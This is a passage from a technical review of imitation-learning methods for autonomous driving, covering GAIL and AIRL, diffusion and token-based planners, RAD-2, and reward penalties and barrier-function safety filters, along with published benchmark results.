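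GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. The review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) describes this as a limit on learning beyond the training situations, because a developer who changes the car or the road has no reward for retraining the policy. The discriminator cannot serve as that reward, since after successful training it outputs 0.5 for every input.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds the reward into the discriminator. It fixes the discriminator's form as

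D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. A line of algebra then gives log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s). A policy trained on this quantity maximises f, plus a bonus for staying unpredictable. At the optimum D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f now holds what the demonstrations contain about the driver's preferences.

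Those preferences remain ambiguous. A driver who cares only about reaching the exit of a roundabout, and one who also feels rewarded for each metre of progress towards it, may drive in exactly the same way. Recordings cannot separate the two. The difference matters if the learned reward has absorbed how the training car responds to its pedals, because it may then favour the wrong actions on a wet road. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

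f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term h captures the rewards for progress, which cancel out over a trajectory, and g is meant to capture the underlying preference. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if each action has a predictable result, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a further technical condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also requires a state-only reward. This requirement is awkward for driving because people dislike hard braking, which is an action. The developer can address this by including the car's acceleration in the state.

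In Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the test environment matched the training environment, and far better when the two differed. The reward in their paper has one sign in the background section and the opposite sign in the algorithm, so anyone implementing AIRL should check the sign.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies AIRL to motorway lane changes. The policy chooses among five decisions, such as "move alongside this gap" or "change lanes now", and ordinary controllers carry them out. With hand-written rewards added inside the discriminator, the method beat plain AIRL and GAIL and performed nearly as well as the expert. But the expert was a rule-based program with full access to the models controlling the other cars. The results are therefore evidence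 about AIRL in interactive traffic, but not about how well it imitates people.

### Waymo's version

Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, applied the adversarial method to city streets, with over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They cut the data into ten million ten-second segments. (The segments presumably overlap. Laid end to end they would last almost 28,000 hours, which for 100,000 miles means an average speed below 4 mph.)

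The main change is to replace the black-box simulator with one that the algorithm can differentiate through. An action is the change in the car's position and heading, so the next state is s′ = s + a. If the discriminator gives a low output because the car is too near the kerb at second five, the training can calculate how each earlier action contributed and correct it, without the noisy trial-and-error estimates of ordinary GAIL. However, nothing in this simulator stops a car from sliding sideways, so on the road a separate controller would have to turn the requested motion into a feasible one.

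Their discriminator receives only states. Bronstein and colleagues do not explain the choice, though it probably loses little when an action is just the difference between two successive states. The policy outputs a mixture of eight bell curves, so it can represent both going and waiting. It also receives a route, which a search over the lane map produces, much as a navigation app would. The training loss adds cloning to the adversarial part:

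L = λ_D·L_discriminator + λ_P·L_policy + λ_BC·L_cloning,

with twice as much weight on each adversarial term as on cloning. The policy's term is −log D, which corresponds to the log D reward in the table above.

They tested on 82,198 segments with the other road users replaying their recordings. A segment counts as a success if the car follows the route without colliding or leaving the road. The figures are percentages of segments:

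| Driver | Success | Left the route | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert | 98.62 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Cloning, with route | 94.18 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial, with route | 97.45 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Both losses, with route | 98.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Both losses, no route | 89.84 | 8.93 | 1.25 | 0.73 |

The adversarially trained policy has about a quarter as many collisions as the cloned policy. Combining adversarial training with cloning cuts collisions by a further third and halves the number of times the car leaves the road. Withholding the route lowers the best policy's success rate by about eight percentage points, mainly because the car sometimes takes the wrong turn.

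Bronstein and colleagues report that their best policy achieves 99.6% of the expert's success rate, but the most important difference in their table is in collisions. The policy collided in 0.77% of segments, about fifteen times the expert's rate of 0.05%. The success rates are nearly equal because the expert left its planned route more often, and a missed turn counts the same as a crash. A rate of 0.77% per ten seconds is one collision for every 22 minutes of driving. Some of these collisions are surely artefacts, since the simulator treats vehicles as boxes, the replayed cars cannot react, and even the expert's rate would mean hitting something every five or six hours. But the box approximation applies to both drivers, and the researchers write that an imitating planner needs additional safety measures.

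The policy did worse on routes the expert had not taken. On 18,593 segments that offered a choice of route, its success rate fell from 97.1% on the expert's route to 89.7% on a different one, and its collision rate rose from 0.7% to 4.4%. The cloned policy's success rate fell further, from 92.2% to 80.3%. Part of the drop comes from the replayed traffic, which moves as if the car had taken the expert's route. In a smaller set of busy scenes, using a reactive model to control the eight nearest road users cut the best policy's collision rate from 14.1% to 7.3%.

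These metrics cover crashes, road edges and routes, but not human-likeness. The only figure related to driving style suggests a small difference, with the best policy travelling about 5% further along its route than the expert did in the same time.

### How training fails

The policy trains on a reward that changes every round, so training can easily become unstable. The collision rate then jumps up and down between rounds, or two runs that differ only in their random seed produce very different policies. The average reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving, because a value of 0.69 can mean that the policy is perfect or that the discriminator has learned nothing. Developers therefore need to plot quantities that don't depend on the discriminator, such as distance driven before a crash.

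Li and colleagues tested the usual stabilising techniques by measuring the average distance a car covered in their racing simulator. Cloning reached 702 and plain GAIL 914. A version with the Wasserstein objective, a bonus for speed and a replay buffer, which keeps examples of driving from earlier rounds in the discriminator's training data, reached 1,227. Removing the buffer reduced the distance to 1,031, the largest drop from removing any single technique. The full version went further than the human demonstrator, who reached 1,204, but it had the speed bonus, and the human's driving was only an example to copy.

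Collapse onto a few behaviours is harder to notice, because a policy that always waits at the roundabout can have respectable average errors. It can be detected by running the same scene a hundred times and counting how often the policy enters. If half the recorded drivers entered and the policy never does, it has collapsed. Methods with style codes can also collapse onto a single code. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer removed the term that spreads drivers across the codes, the classifier assigned every driver to the same code. Its accuracy at recovering the code rose to 100%, but its agreement with the true styles was zero.

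A discriminator can also become too accurate too early in training. If D is 0.01 for one bad manoeuvre and 0.001 for a worse one, the rewards −log(1 − D) are about 0.01 and 0.001, and the policy can barely distinguish them. The symptom is a discriminator with nearly perfect accuracy while the policy stops improving. Wang and colleagues had this problem when training a policy to change lanes, and added a −log D term to the policy's loss. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a related problem when they considered a critic with memory. Such a critic overfits, and gives large negative scores at the start of a run even to a car that closely resembles a real driver.

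The discriminator can sometimes identify recorded tracks by artefacts from the camera and smoothing, which simulated tracks lack, instead of by how the car drives. It then rewards the policy for imitating measurement noise, and the simulated car may begin to twitch as the recorded ones do. A developer can check for this by replaying the recorded human actions in the simulator and training a new discriminator to distinguish the resulting tracks from the original recordings. Both sets contain the same human driving, so accuracy well above 50% comes from artefacts. The developer should then remove or coarsen the inputs responsible before training the policy again.

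## Training diffusion and token-based driving policies

A network trained to minimise squared error averages different drivers' choices, as in the earlier roundabout example. If a large box has fallen onto the road, and half the recorded drivers steer two metres to its left and half two metres to its right, the average path runs straight into the box.

Averaging can reduce a planner's measured error. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a planner. They let it take its single most likely action at each step and trained it to return to the recorded path, even if it had been heading somewhere else. Its average distance from the human path fell from 1.36 to 1.18 metres, the lowest of the versions they compared. But it left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.5%, which they attribute to averaging.

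GAIL partly avoids this problem because its discriminator soon learns that nobody drives into the box. However, Zhang and colleagues list unstable training, overfitted discriminators and collapse onto a few behaviours as its persistent problems. Diffusion models and token-based policies have largely replaced it. A diffusion model gradually refines random noise into a whole path, while a token-based policy picks short pieces of motion from a fixed set. Both can learn varied behaviour from recordings alone, with an ordinary supervised loss.

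### Turning noise into a path

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, built Diffusion Planner, which several 2026 planners extend or use as a baseline. It plans eight seconds ahead at ten points a second, and predicts the paths of the nearest vehicles at the same time. One training step goes like this:

1. Take the recorded future paths x₀ and a description of the scene C, which covers lanes, traffic lights, the route and other vehicles' recent movements.
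2. Pick a noise level t at random and blur the paths: x = α·x₀ + σ·ε. Here ε is random noise, and α² + σ² = 1. At low t the paths are almost intact, and at the highest t they are almost pure noise.
3. Have the network μ guess the original paths, and adjust it to reduce ‖μ(x, t, C) − x₀‖².

This is also a squared error, but the network doesn't learn to hit the box because the noisy path contains a hint about which side the driver chose. The network averages the two sides only while the path is mostly noise. If the left-hand path is −1, the right-hand path is +1 and the noisy value is 0.5, the best guess is tanh(0.5·α/σ²). When noise makes up 98% of the variance, the best guess is 0.07, almost the middle. At 50% it is 0.61, and at 10% it is practically 1.

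To plan, the car runs the process in reverse:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Have the network guess the clean paths, μ.
3. Move to a slightly lower noise level, with new values α′ and σ′, by computing x′ = α′·μ + (σ′/σ)·(x − α·μ).
4. Repeat until no noise is left.

That is the simplest sampler. Diffusion Planner uses a faster, related sampler to produce about 20 plans a second. If the starting noise happens to lean right, it develops into a path on the right, and different starting noise can give a path on the left.

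Diffusion Planner scored 89.9 on nuPlan's validation scenes with log replay and 82.8 with reactive traffic, the best results among the purely learned planners that Zheng and colleagues compared. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from Dauner and colleagues, scored 92.8 and 92.1. Diffusion Planner beat it only when an existing module adjusted and scored its output, which raised its scores to 94.3 and 92.9. Zheng and colleagues describe these scores as surpassing human performance, but the human entry is a replayed recording that cannot respond to reactive traffic, and its log-replay score is less than one point lower.

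But rules tuned to one benchmark can transfer badly. On recordings from a delivery vehicle that drives cautiously in bike lanes, Diffusion Planner scored 92 and the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 81.

Diffusion changes the form of a policy's output but does not reduce covariate shift, because the model still trains on states that a human reached. To address this, Zheng and colleagues randomly shift the car's starting state during training and interpolate a smooth path back to the recorded path. Removing this step lowered the score on one test set from 89 to 77. Giving the network the car's own speed, acceleration and turn rate lowered it from 89 to 79, probably because the network could then extend the current motion and rely less on the scene.

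Diffusion Planner learns a wider range of behavior than it shows in normal driving. When it was given no route, its sampled plans at one junction included turning left, turning right and going straight. In normal driving, it uses "low-temperature" sampling, which reduces randomness to make plans more stable. A high nuPlan score is therefore not evidence that the car's choices are distributed like human choices.

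Newer learned planners have narrowed the gap to rule-based ones. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, against 81.6 for Diffusion Planner and 84.5 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed still leads *ExecDiffuser* by five points on the validation scenes with reactive traffic. InterPlan is a harder test, which *G2DP* (2026) describes as 335 handcrafted, highly interactive scenarios. *ExecDiffuser* scores 38 on it and Diffusion Planner scores 25.

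### Steering the samples

A developer can change how a trained diffusion model drives without retraining it. The technique, called guidance, uses an energy function E that is large for unwanted paths. If q is the distribution of paths the model learned, guidance aims to sample from

p(x₀) ∝ q(x₀)·exp(−E(x₀)).

If two paths are equally likely under q and one has an energy E that is 2 higher, it becomes about seven times less likely than the other. At each denoising step, the sampler calculates how moving each point of the path would change E, then shifts the path towards lower energy. Zheng and colleagues defined energy functions for target speed, comfort, distance to other vehicles and distance outside the drivable area. The function must be differentiable, which rules out a yes-or-no test for a crash.

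Using one energy alone can cause a different kind of failure. In one of their scenes, the collision energy made the car swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind, and adding the drivable-area energy kept it on the road. Guidance only shifts probabilities, so a colliding path remains possible if the model assigns it a high enough probability before guidance.

A further weakness is that the sampler needs the energy of the finished path while the path is still noisy. Diffusion Planner uses the energy of the network's current guess. Early in sampling, that guess may be the average path through the box, so the correction responds to a collision that no finished sample would have. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, note that such approximations are typically reliable only near the end of denoising. Their alternative, DAPSE, repeatedly adjusts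 a clean path at every noise level:

x₀ ← x₀ − η∇[‖x₀ − μ‖²/(2r²)] − ηβ∇E(x₀) + √(2η)·ε.

The first correction keeps the path close to the network's guess, and r sets how close. The second lowers the path's energy, and β sets how strongly. The size of each adjustment is η, and the last term adds a little noise. The sampler then blurs the adjusted path to the next noise level and repeats the process, so later steps can undo an early mistake. DAPSE has more settings to tune, and Pal and colleagues went back to the simpler approximation when they used the same model to make other cars drive dangerously.

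### Shorter sampling with anchors

Each denoising step requires another pass through the network, and the added delay is a serious problem in a moving car. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay by converting Transfuser, an end-to-end planner that outputs a single path from camera and lidar data, into a diffusion model. The paper also found that 20 different noise samples produced nearly the same path, so plain diffusion can collapse onto one behaviour, as GAIL can.

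To fix this, DiffusionDrive starts from typical driving paths. It groups the training paths into 20 clusters and uses the centre of each as an "anchor", such as a left turn or a lane change. The model adds a little noise to every anchor and needs only two steps to turn the results into paths. It also gives each path a confidence score, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The table shows the changes that led to DiffusionDrive, with times from a desktop graphics card. Diversity is one minus the average overlap between each path and all the paths together.

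| Planner | Denoising steps | Planning time | Diversity | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | none | 0.2 ms | 0% | 84.0 |
| With plain diffusion | 20 | 130 ms | 11% | 84.6 |
| With anchors | 2 | 13.8 ms | 70% | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 2 | 7.6 ms | 74% | 88.1 |

The score rose most in the last row, where Liao and colleagues redesigned the network that relates each path to the scene. Diversity barely changed at that step. They call these results closed-loop, but in NAVSIM a plan never changes what the car sees next.

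Each recording contains only one human path, so the model learns to correct only the anchor nearest to that path and to give the other 19 low confidence. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionDriveV2*, found that many of DiffusionDrive's neglected candidates collide. When the candidates were ranked, apparently by NAVSIM's own score, the best in each scene averaged 93.5, but the ten best averaged 75.3. DiffusionDrive therefore relies heavily on its confidence scores to avoid the bad candidates.

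Zou and colleagues added reinforcement learning that compares variants of the same anchor with each other, so that a left turn isn't scored against driving straight on, and penalises every collision. The average score of the ten best paths rose to 84.4, while diversity on their own measure fell from 42 to 30. The path the car chose scored 91.2, up from 88.1. Most of that gain came from progress, which rose from 82.2 to 87.5, while the collision component rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

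There is little evidence of how diffusion planners perform on real vehicles. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists six whose developers had tested them only on replayed data or in Python simulators, including Diffusion Planner and DiffusionDrive. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) reports running a compressed planner on a car's onboard computer, where 15 denoising steps took 66.5 milliseconds. The road trial covered two urban situations and gave only qualitative results.

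### Driving one token at a time

Language models generate text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. SMART generates traffic in the same way. Its tokens are 2,048 half-second motions, such as "brake gently while drifting left", obtained by clustering recorded movements. For each road user, the network outputs a probability for every motion. The simulator draws one motion from these probabilities, moves the road user and feeds the new positions back into the network. Eight seconds of driving takes 16 tokens per road user.

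Training minimises −log π(c), where c is the token closest to what the person did. For the box in the road, the loss is lowest when the policy assigns a probability of one half to a token for steering left, one half to a token for steering right, and almost nothing to the token for going straight on. The policy outputs these probabilities explicitly, so a developer can check them against the recorded proportions.

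The fixed set of motion tokens limits precision, since real motion rarely matches a token exactly. SMART also samples each road user's next token independently, given what everyone has done so far. Two cars can therefore pull into the same gap, and neither can react until half a second later.

Token policies suffer from covariate shift too. The obvious correction is to let the model drive and train it to return to the recording, but this fails when the model makes a different reasonable choice. If it turns right where the human turned left, the "correct" next token would send it back across the junction. CAT-K, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids most such cases:

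1. Train the policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let it drive from the start of a recorded scene. At each step, take its K most likely tokens and use the one that ends closest to the recorded position.
3. Label that step with whichever of the 2,048 tokens would best bring the road user back to the recording.
4. Train on these labels, and repeat.

The car makes mistakes typical of its own policy but stays close enough to the recording for the labels to make sense. With K = 1 it always takes the most probable token, and with K = 2,048 the method is equivalent to cloning. Cloning alone scored 0.758 on Waymo's realism score, which is higher when simulated behaviour is closer to the recordings. Fine-tuning with K = 32 raised the score to 0.762, but K = 5 lowered it to 0.742 and K = 1 lowered it to 0.636.

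On Waymo's public leaderboard, CAT-K raised the score of a 7-million-parameter model from 0.759 to 0.770, above the 0.761 of a 102-million-parameter version of SMART. Part of the gain came from better tuning, since careful behavior cloning brought the small model to 0.767.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a planner for the ego vehicle alone and report 25.7% fewer collisions. Across the 880 test scenes, that is a drop from about 50 collisions to 37, and much of it could be due to chance. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports at-fault collisions in 1.6% of runs for SMART with CAT-K, more than twice the rate of the paper's best self-play policies.

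Later work uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune these models for realism. *RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes SMART. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) fine-tunes a SMART or CAT-K model in one extra pass through the data, simulating each scene 32 times.

### RAD-2

If a diffusion planner proposes good and bad paths together, the car needs a reliable way to choose. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, pair a diffusion generator with a network they call a discriminator, which scores each proposed path from 0 to 1. Training has four stages:

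1. **Imitation.** The generator learns from about 50,000 hours of recorded driving.
2. **Simulated driving.** The generator proposes 32 paths, the discriminator scores them, and the car keeps to the chosen one for eight steps. To save rendering camera images, the simulator takes the overhead map of features that the perception network computed from the recording, and shifts it to match the car's new position. Other road users therefore follow their recordings.
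3. **Training the discriminator.** It compares four runs from the same starting point and raises the scores of paths chosen in runs that earned more reward than average. The safety reward depends on the moment in the run when the car came closest in time to a collision. The efficiency reward is highest when the car covers 105–110% of the distance the human covered.
4. **Correcting the generator.** Where a collision was near, an algorithm slows down the path the car took. Where the car lagged behind with no danger, it speeds the path up. The generator then trains on the retimed paths. Their shape stays the same, so this stage can teach the car to brake but not to swerve.

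Stages 2 to 4 repeat, with about eight updates of the discriminator for each update of the generator.

The researchers tested each part on 512 scenes chosen for high collision risk and 512 chosen because the imitating planner had made poor progress in them. "Full progress" is the share of scenes in the second set where the car covered the whole reference distance. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Collided | At fault | Full progress |
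|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3 | 26.4 | 51.6 |
| Plus corrected generator | 28.7 | 10.4 | 39.1 |
| Plus corrected generator and more imitation | 40.3 | 19.7 | 52.7 |
| Plus trained discriminator only | 33.7 | 16.6 | 72.8 |
| All parts | 23.4 | 9.2 | 73.6 |

The full system collides 56% less often than the imitating planner. Correcting the generator prevents more collisions than training the discriminator does, but also slows the car. Further imitation then raises the reported collision rate from 28.7% to 40.3%, although Gao, Chen and colleagues write that this step restores the car's pace while keeping the safety gains. The resulting version is still safer than imitation alone but barely faster, and the large gain in progress comes from the discriminator.

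In a second, photorealistic simulator, RAD-2 had only a small advantage over strong rivals. It collided in 25.0% of 256 scenes, compared with 26.9% for Senna-2, an earlier system. Their at-fault collision rates were nearly equal, at 7.8% for RAD-2 and 7.7% for Senna-2.

The discriminator in RAD-2 has little in common with GAIL's. GAIL's discriminator scores how human a state and action look, and the finished car drives without it. RAD-2's is trained on the outcomes of simulated drives, without examples labelled "human" or "policy", to predict how well a path will turn out, and it runs in the car at every decision. Its scores are therefore not direct evidence of human-likeness, and its efficiency reward deliberately favours driving slightly faster than the human did. The resemblance to human driving comes mainly from the generator's imitation training.

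### Choosing a method

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey on NVIDIA's research site, classifies closed-loop training by the source of the car's actions, the source of the environment's response, and the training objective. The actions can come from the policy itself or from perturbed demonstrations. The response can come from real roads, a simulator, generated video or a learned model of how the world changes. The objective can be imitation, reinforcement learning or both.

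Diffusion Planner has the simplest setup, since it perturbs demonstrations and uses no simulator. CAT-K follows the policy's own actions but keeps them close to the recording, so it needs only a rule for moving vehicles from one position to the next. RAD-2 lets the policy move freely and uses both objectives, but it requires building a simulator for sensor features. Letting a car stray further from the recording allows it to learn from more of its own mistakes, but makes the recording less useful for determining what it should do next.

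| | GAIL | Diffusion | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a simulator | Throughout training | None for imitation; needed for reinforcement learning | None for cloning; a simple one for CAT-K |
| Sampling cost | One network pass per action | One pass per denoising step, from 2 with anchors to 20 without | One pass per half-second of motion |
| Variety of behaviour | Often narrows; style codes help | Wide in principle; plain versions can collapse, and anchors restore variety | Wide, with probabilities a developer can inspect |
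| Typical failure | Unstable training and jittery steering | Colliding paths among the good ones; drift from the recorded states | Drift from the recorded states; coarse motion |

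## Adding penalties and safety checks to an imitating policy

Imitation alone does not penalize a policy specifically for crashing. GAIL's discriminator and the losses used to train diffusion and token-based policies measure only how closely the driving resembles the recordings, which contain almost no crashes. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the result in end-to-end systems, which often plan paths that look human but may be unsafe.

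Developers can penalise unsafe behaviour during training, check each action while the car drives, or do both. Penalties are easy to add but don't guarantee that any particular action is safe. Checks can provide stronger guarantees, as long as other drivers behave as the developers assumed.

### Penalties in the reward

Reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL) subtracts a penalty from the imitation reward whenever the policy does something on the developer's list of bad behaviour. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added it to PS-GAIL, which trains one network to drive many cars. If U is the set of listed state-action pairs and r is the penalty, the objective becomes

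min over π, max over D of E_human[D(s, a)] − E_policy[D(s, a)] + r · E_policy[1_U],

where D is the critic's score and 1_U is 1 for a pair in U and 0 for any other. The penalty has two forms, each scaled by a constant R:

| Event | Binary penalty | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R on contact | R on contact |
| Leaving the road | R once the car is 10 cm past the edge | Rises from 0 to R, starting 50 cm inside the edge |
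| Hard braking | R/2 at 3 m/s² or more | Rises from 0 at 2 m/s² to R/2 at 3 m/s² |

If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. The best values of R were 2,000 for the binary form and 1,000 for the smoothed one. Braking at 2.5 m/s² therefore incurs no penalty in the binary form and a penalty of 250 in the smoothed form. The smoothed form penalizes the policy earlier, which should make it easier to learn which action led to the problem.

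The researchers trained on the first 15 minutes of a Los Angeles motorway recording from NGSIM and tested on the remaining 30, with the policy driving 100 cars at once for 20 seconds. RAIL crashed, left the road and braked hard less often than PS-GAIL. It also stayed closer to the recorded cars' positions and speeds, and its lane changes and following gaps were more human-like, although no penalty covered either. Human-likeness improved along with safety because people rarely crash or leave the road.

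Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training with an outright ban on U still converges to the human occupancy if the demonstrations never enter U. If people in the recordings brake harder than 3 m/s², a policy trained with the ban cannot reproduce that braking. In practice RAIL applies finite penalties instead, and their sizes need care. At ten decisions a second, a fifth of a second of hard braking incurs the same penalty as one step in collision. In a simulator that ends the run on contact, a policy could score higher by crashing than by braking, depending on how much imitation reward it loses by ending early.

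The improvement did not appear in a later test. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) compared RAIL with plain GAIL on German motorway recordings. RAIL crashed or left the road in 22% of runs with one kind of policy network and 11% with another, compared with 13% and 11% for plain GAIL. Geiger and Straehle suggest that their small dataset may be partly responsible.

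### Why a heavier penalty may not help

Suppose a demonstrator accelerates at 3 m/s² where the safe limit is 2 m/s². A policy trained with a squared imitation error and a squared penalty of weight λ minimises

½(a − 3)² + (λ/2)(a − 2)²

for accelerations a above the limit. The minimum is at a = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2.5 for λ = 1, 2.09 for λ = 10 and 2.01 for λ = 100. The policy always ends up slightly over the limit, because the penalty vanishes there while the imitation error still pulls upwards. A larger λ narrows the gap, but training then needs smaller steps to stay stable.

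Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, tested an alternative that keeps the two aims apart. After each imitation step, training takes up to eight safety steps. In each one, a safety filter finds the closest safe action to the one the network proposes, and training moves the network towards it. They used a simulated racing car, alone on a track, and counted a violation if it strayed too far from the centreline or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. Both the penalty and the safety steps have a weight:

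| Training | Runs with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of an expert corrected by the filter | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (the best tried) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Separate safety steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The heavier penalty made the car slower and less safe. Correcting the expert's actions helped, but even a policy trained only on safe examples broke the limits in one of every fifteen runs.

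Most of the improvement came from the situations the policy practised in. Training followed DAgger, with an automatic expert labelling the states the policy reached. When Cao and Borrelli trained a new policy by plain cloning on data from one run with safety steps, it had violations in 3.6% of runs, compared with 31% when the data came from an ordinary run. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the training states, and the racing task does not meet its conditions, so they still recommend keeping a safety filter in the finished car.

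### Barriers around unsafe states

A barrier penalty starts to rise before the car reaches a limit. Acerbo and colleagues, who recorded one driver in a Toyota Prius, put such penalties into the loss of a cloned planner. Their network outputs three points that shape a smooth curve, which always lies inside the area spanned by those points and the car's own position. Keeping the points within the lane therefore keeps the whole path inside it, at least on a straight road. The loss adds

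1000 · ln(1 + eᶻ)

for each point and each limit, where z is how far the point lies beyond the limit and is negative inside it. There are limits for both lane edges and for the car ahead, which the planner assumes will hold its speed. The penalty never falls quite to zero, so it also pushes a car that is well inside its lane towards the middle, even if the human driver preferred to sit to one side.

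In a simulated copy of a real drive, the cloned planner drifted out of its lane within a few seconds, while the barrier version stayed in its lane. On an artificial bend, the barrier version generally did better, but it still broke the safety limits, which included coming within a second of hitting the car ahead, in three scenarios where that car was driving at close to the slowest speed tested. The loss only discourages violations during training and nothing checks the path afterwards, although Acerbo and colleagues describe the constraints as formally guaranteed.

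Control theory has a stricter version. A *control barrier function* h(s) is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin:

h(next state) − h(state) ≥ −α·h(state).

If h is the clearance in metres and α is 0.2, a car with 10 metres of clearance may lose at most 2 metres in one step. With 1 metre left, it may lose at most 20 centimetres. The allowed loss shrinks as the car nears the limit, so the car cannot cross it, provided that an action satisfying the condition is always available.

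Such a function is difficult to write by hand. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn it by making GAIL's discriminator take this form. They treat every state in the demonstrations as safe and every state the learner reaches as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, and they warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations.

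The test used a small robot car driving around obstacles, with 20 trials per method. GAIL alone collided in 10 trials and never reached the goal. Adding the barrier cut collisions to zero, but the car reached the goal only once. A method that plans ahead using the learned barrier also had no collisions and reached the goal 13 times, so the need to avoid collisions does not by itself explain why GAIL with the barrier did so poorly.

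A barrier can also correct the plan while the car drives. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, did this with Diffusion Planner. At every denoising step, their filter does the following:

1. Convert the network's current guess at the path into steering and acceleration that a real car could produce.
2. Keep the steering, and change the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition against nearby cars.
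3. Add noise to the corrected path and pass it to the next denoising step.

The safety filter does not change the steering, because a filter that can steer may push the car into another lane. In one example, a competing filter avoided a collision at a junction by making the car swerve into the oncoming lane.

Their hardest test used the 68 nuPlan validation scenes in which Diffusion Planner had collided. With the filter, collisions fell from 100% to 10%, while the competing methods still collided in 74–89% of runs. Correcting only the finished path resulted in a 17% collision rate, because the network could not adapt its plan to the correction. On the full validation set with reactive traffic, the overall score rose from 83 to 88, still below the 92 that Zheng and colleagues measured for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

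The filter makes planning five times slower, at about two plans a second. Its guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof that a safe speed always exists assumes the car can stop instantly, and the formula leaves out the other car's movement. A real car needs distance to stop, and another driver can still hit it after it has stopped.

### SHAIL

SHAIL, the second policy that Jamgochian and colleagues tested at the roundabout, chooses among a fixed set of simple controllers called options. Each option has a target speed and a time by which to reach it, and applies the constant acceleration needed to do so. The discriminator still compares states and accelerations with the recordings, so nobody has to label the human driving with decisions such as "hold speed". An option's reward is the sum of the discriminator rewards collected while it controls the car, with later steps counting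 for less.

The learned part of the policy gives each option o a preference ψ(o|s). A separate predictor estimates the probability that the option is safe, and the policy multiplies the two:

π(o|s) ∝ p_safe(s, o) · ψ(o|s).

Suppose the ego vehicle is nearing the roundabout as another car comes around from the left:

| Option | Preference | Probability of being safe | Product | Chance of being chosen |
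|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hold speed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Brake hard | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.49, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The policy now accelerates one time in ten instead of half the time, which is still often for an option with a 90% chance of being unsafe. Over ten such choices, it would have about a two-in-three chance of accelerating at least once. Only a safety probability of zero removes an option completely.

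The chosen option can end early. At each step, control returns to the chooser with probability 1 − p_safe, where p_safe is the predicted safety of continuing the option. If the car is holding its speed and p_safe falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the chance of a new decision at that step rises from 20% to 90%.

In the experiment, Jamgochian and colleagues used a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1. An option gets a 0 if it would lead to a collision, assuming other vehicles keep their current velocity. If accelerating gets a 0 and the other two options get a 1, the policy in the example would hold 60% of the time and brake 40% of the time. Hard braking is always allowed, even when the predictor gives it a 0, because the policy needs at least one option.

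They trained each model five times on four of the five INTERACTION recordings of the roundabout and tested it on the fifth. A run succeeds if it doesn't end in a collision. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human accelerations, where lower is more human-like. The ranges are two standard deviations across the five training runs.

| Model | Success | Distance from the human's position after 10 s | Acceleration divergence |
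|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 56.3% | 21.0 m | 0.061 |
| Behaviour cloning | 40.4% ± 3.1 | 22.5 m | 0.290 |
| GAIL | 51.6% ± 6.8 | 14.7 m | 0.031 |
| SHAIL without the safety layer | 39.9% ± 8.6 | 21.1 m | 0.328 |
| SHAIL | 64.4% ± 6.8 | 18.1 m | 0.300 |

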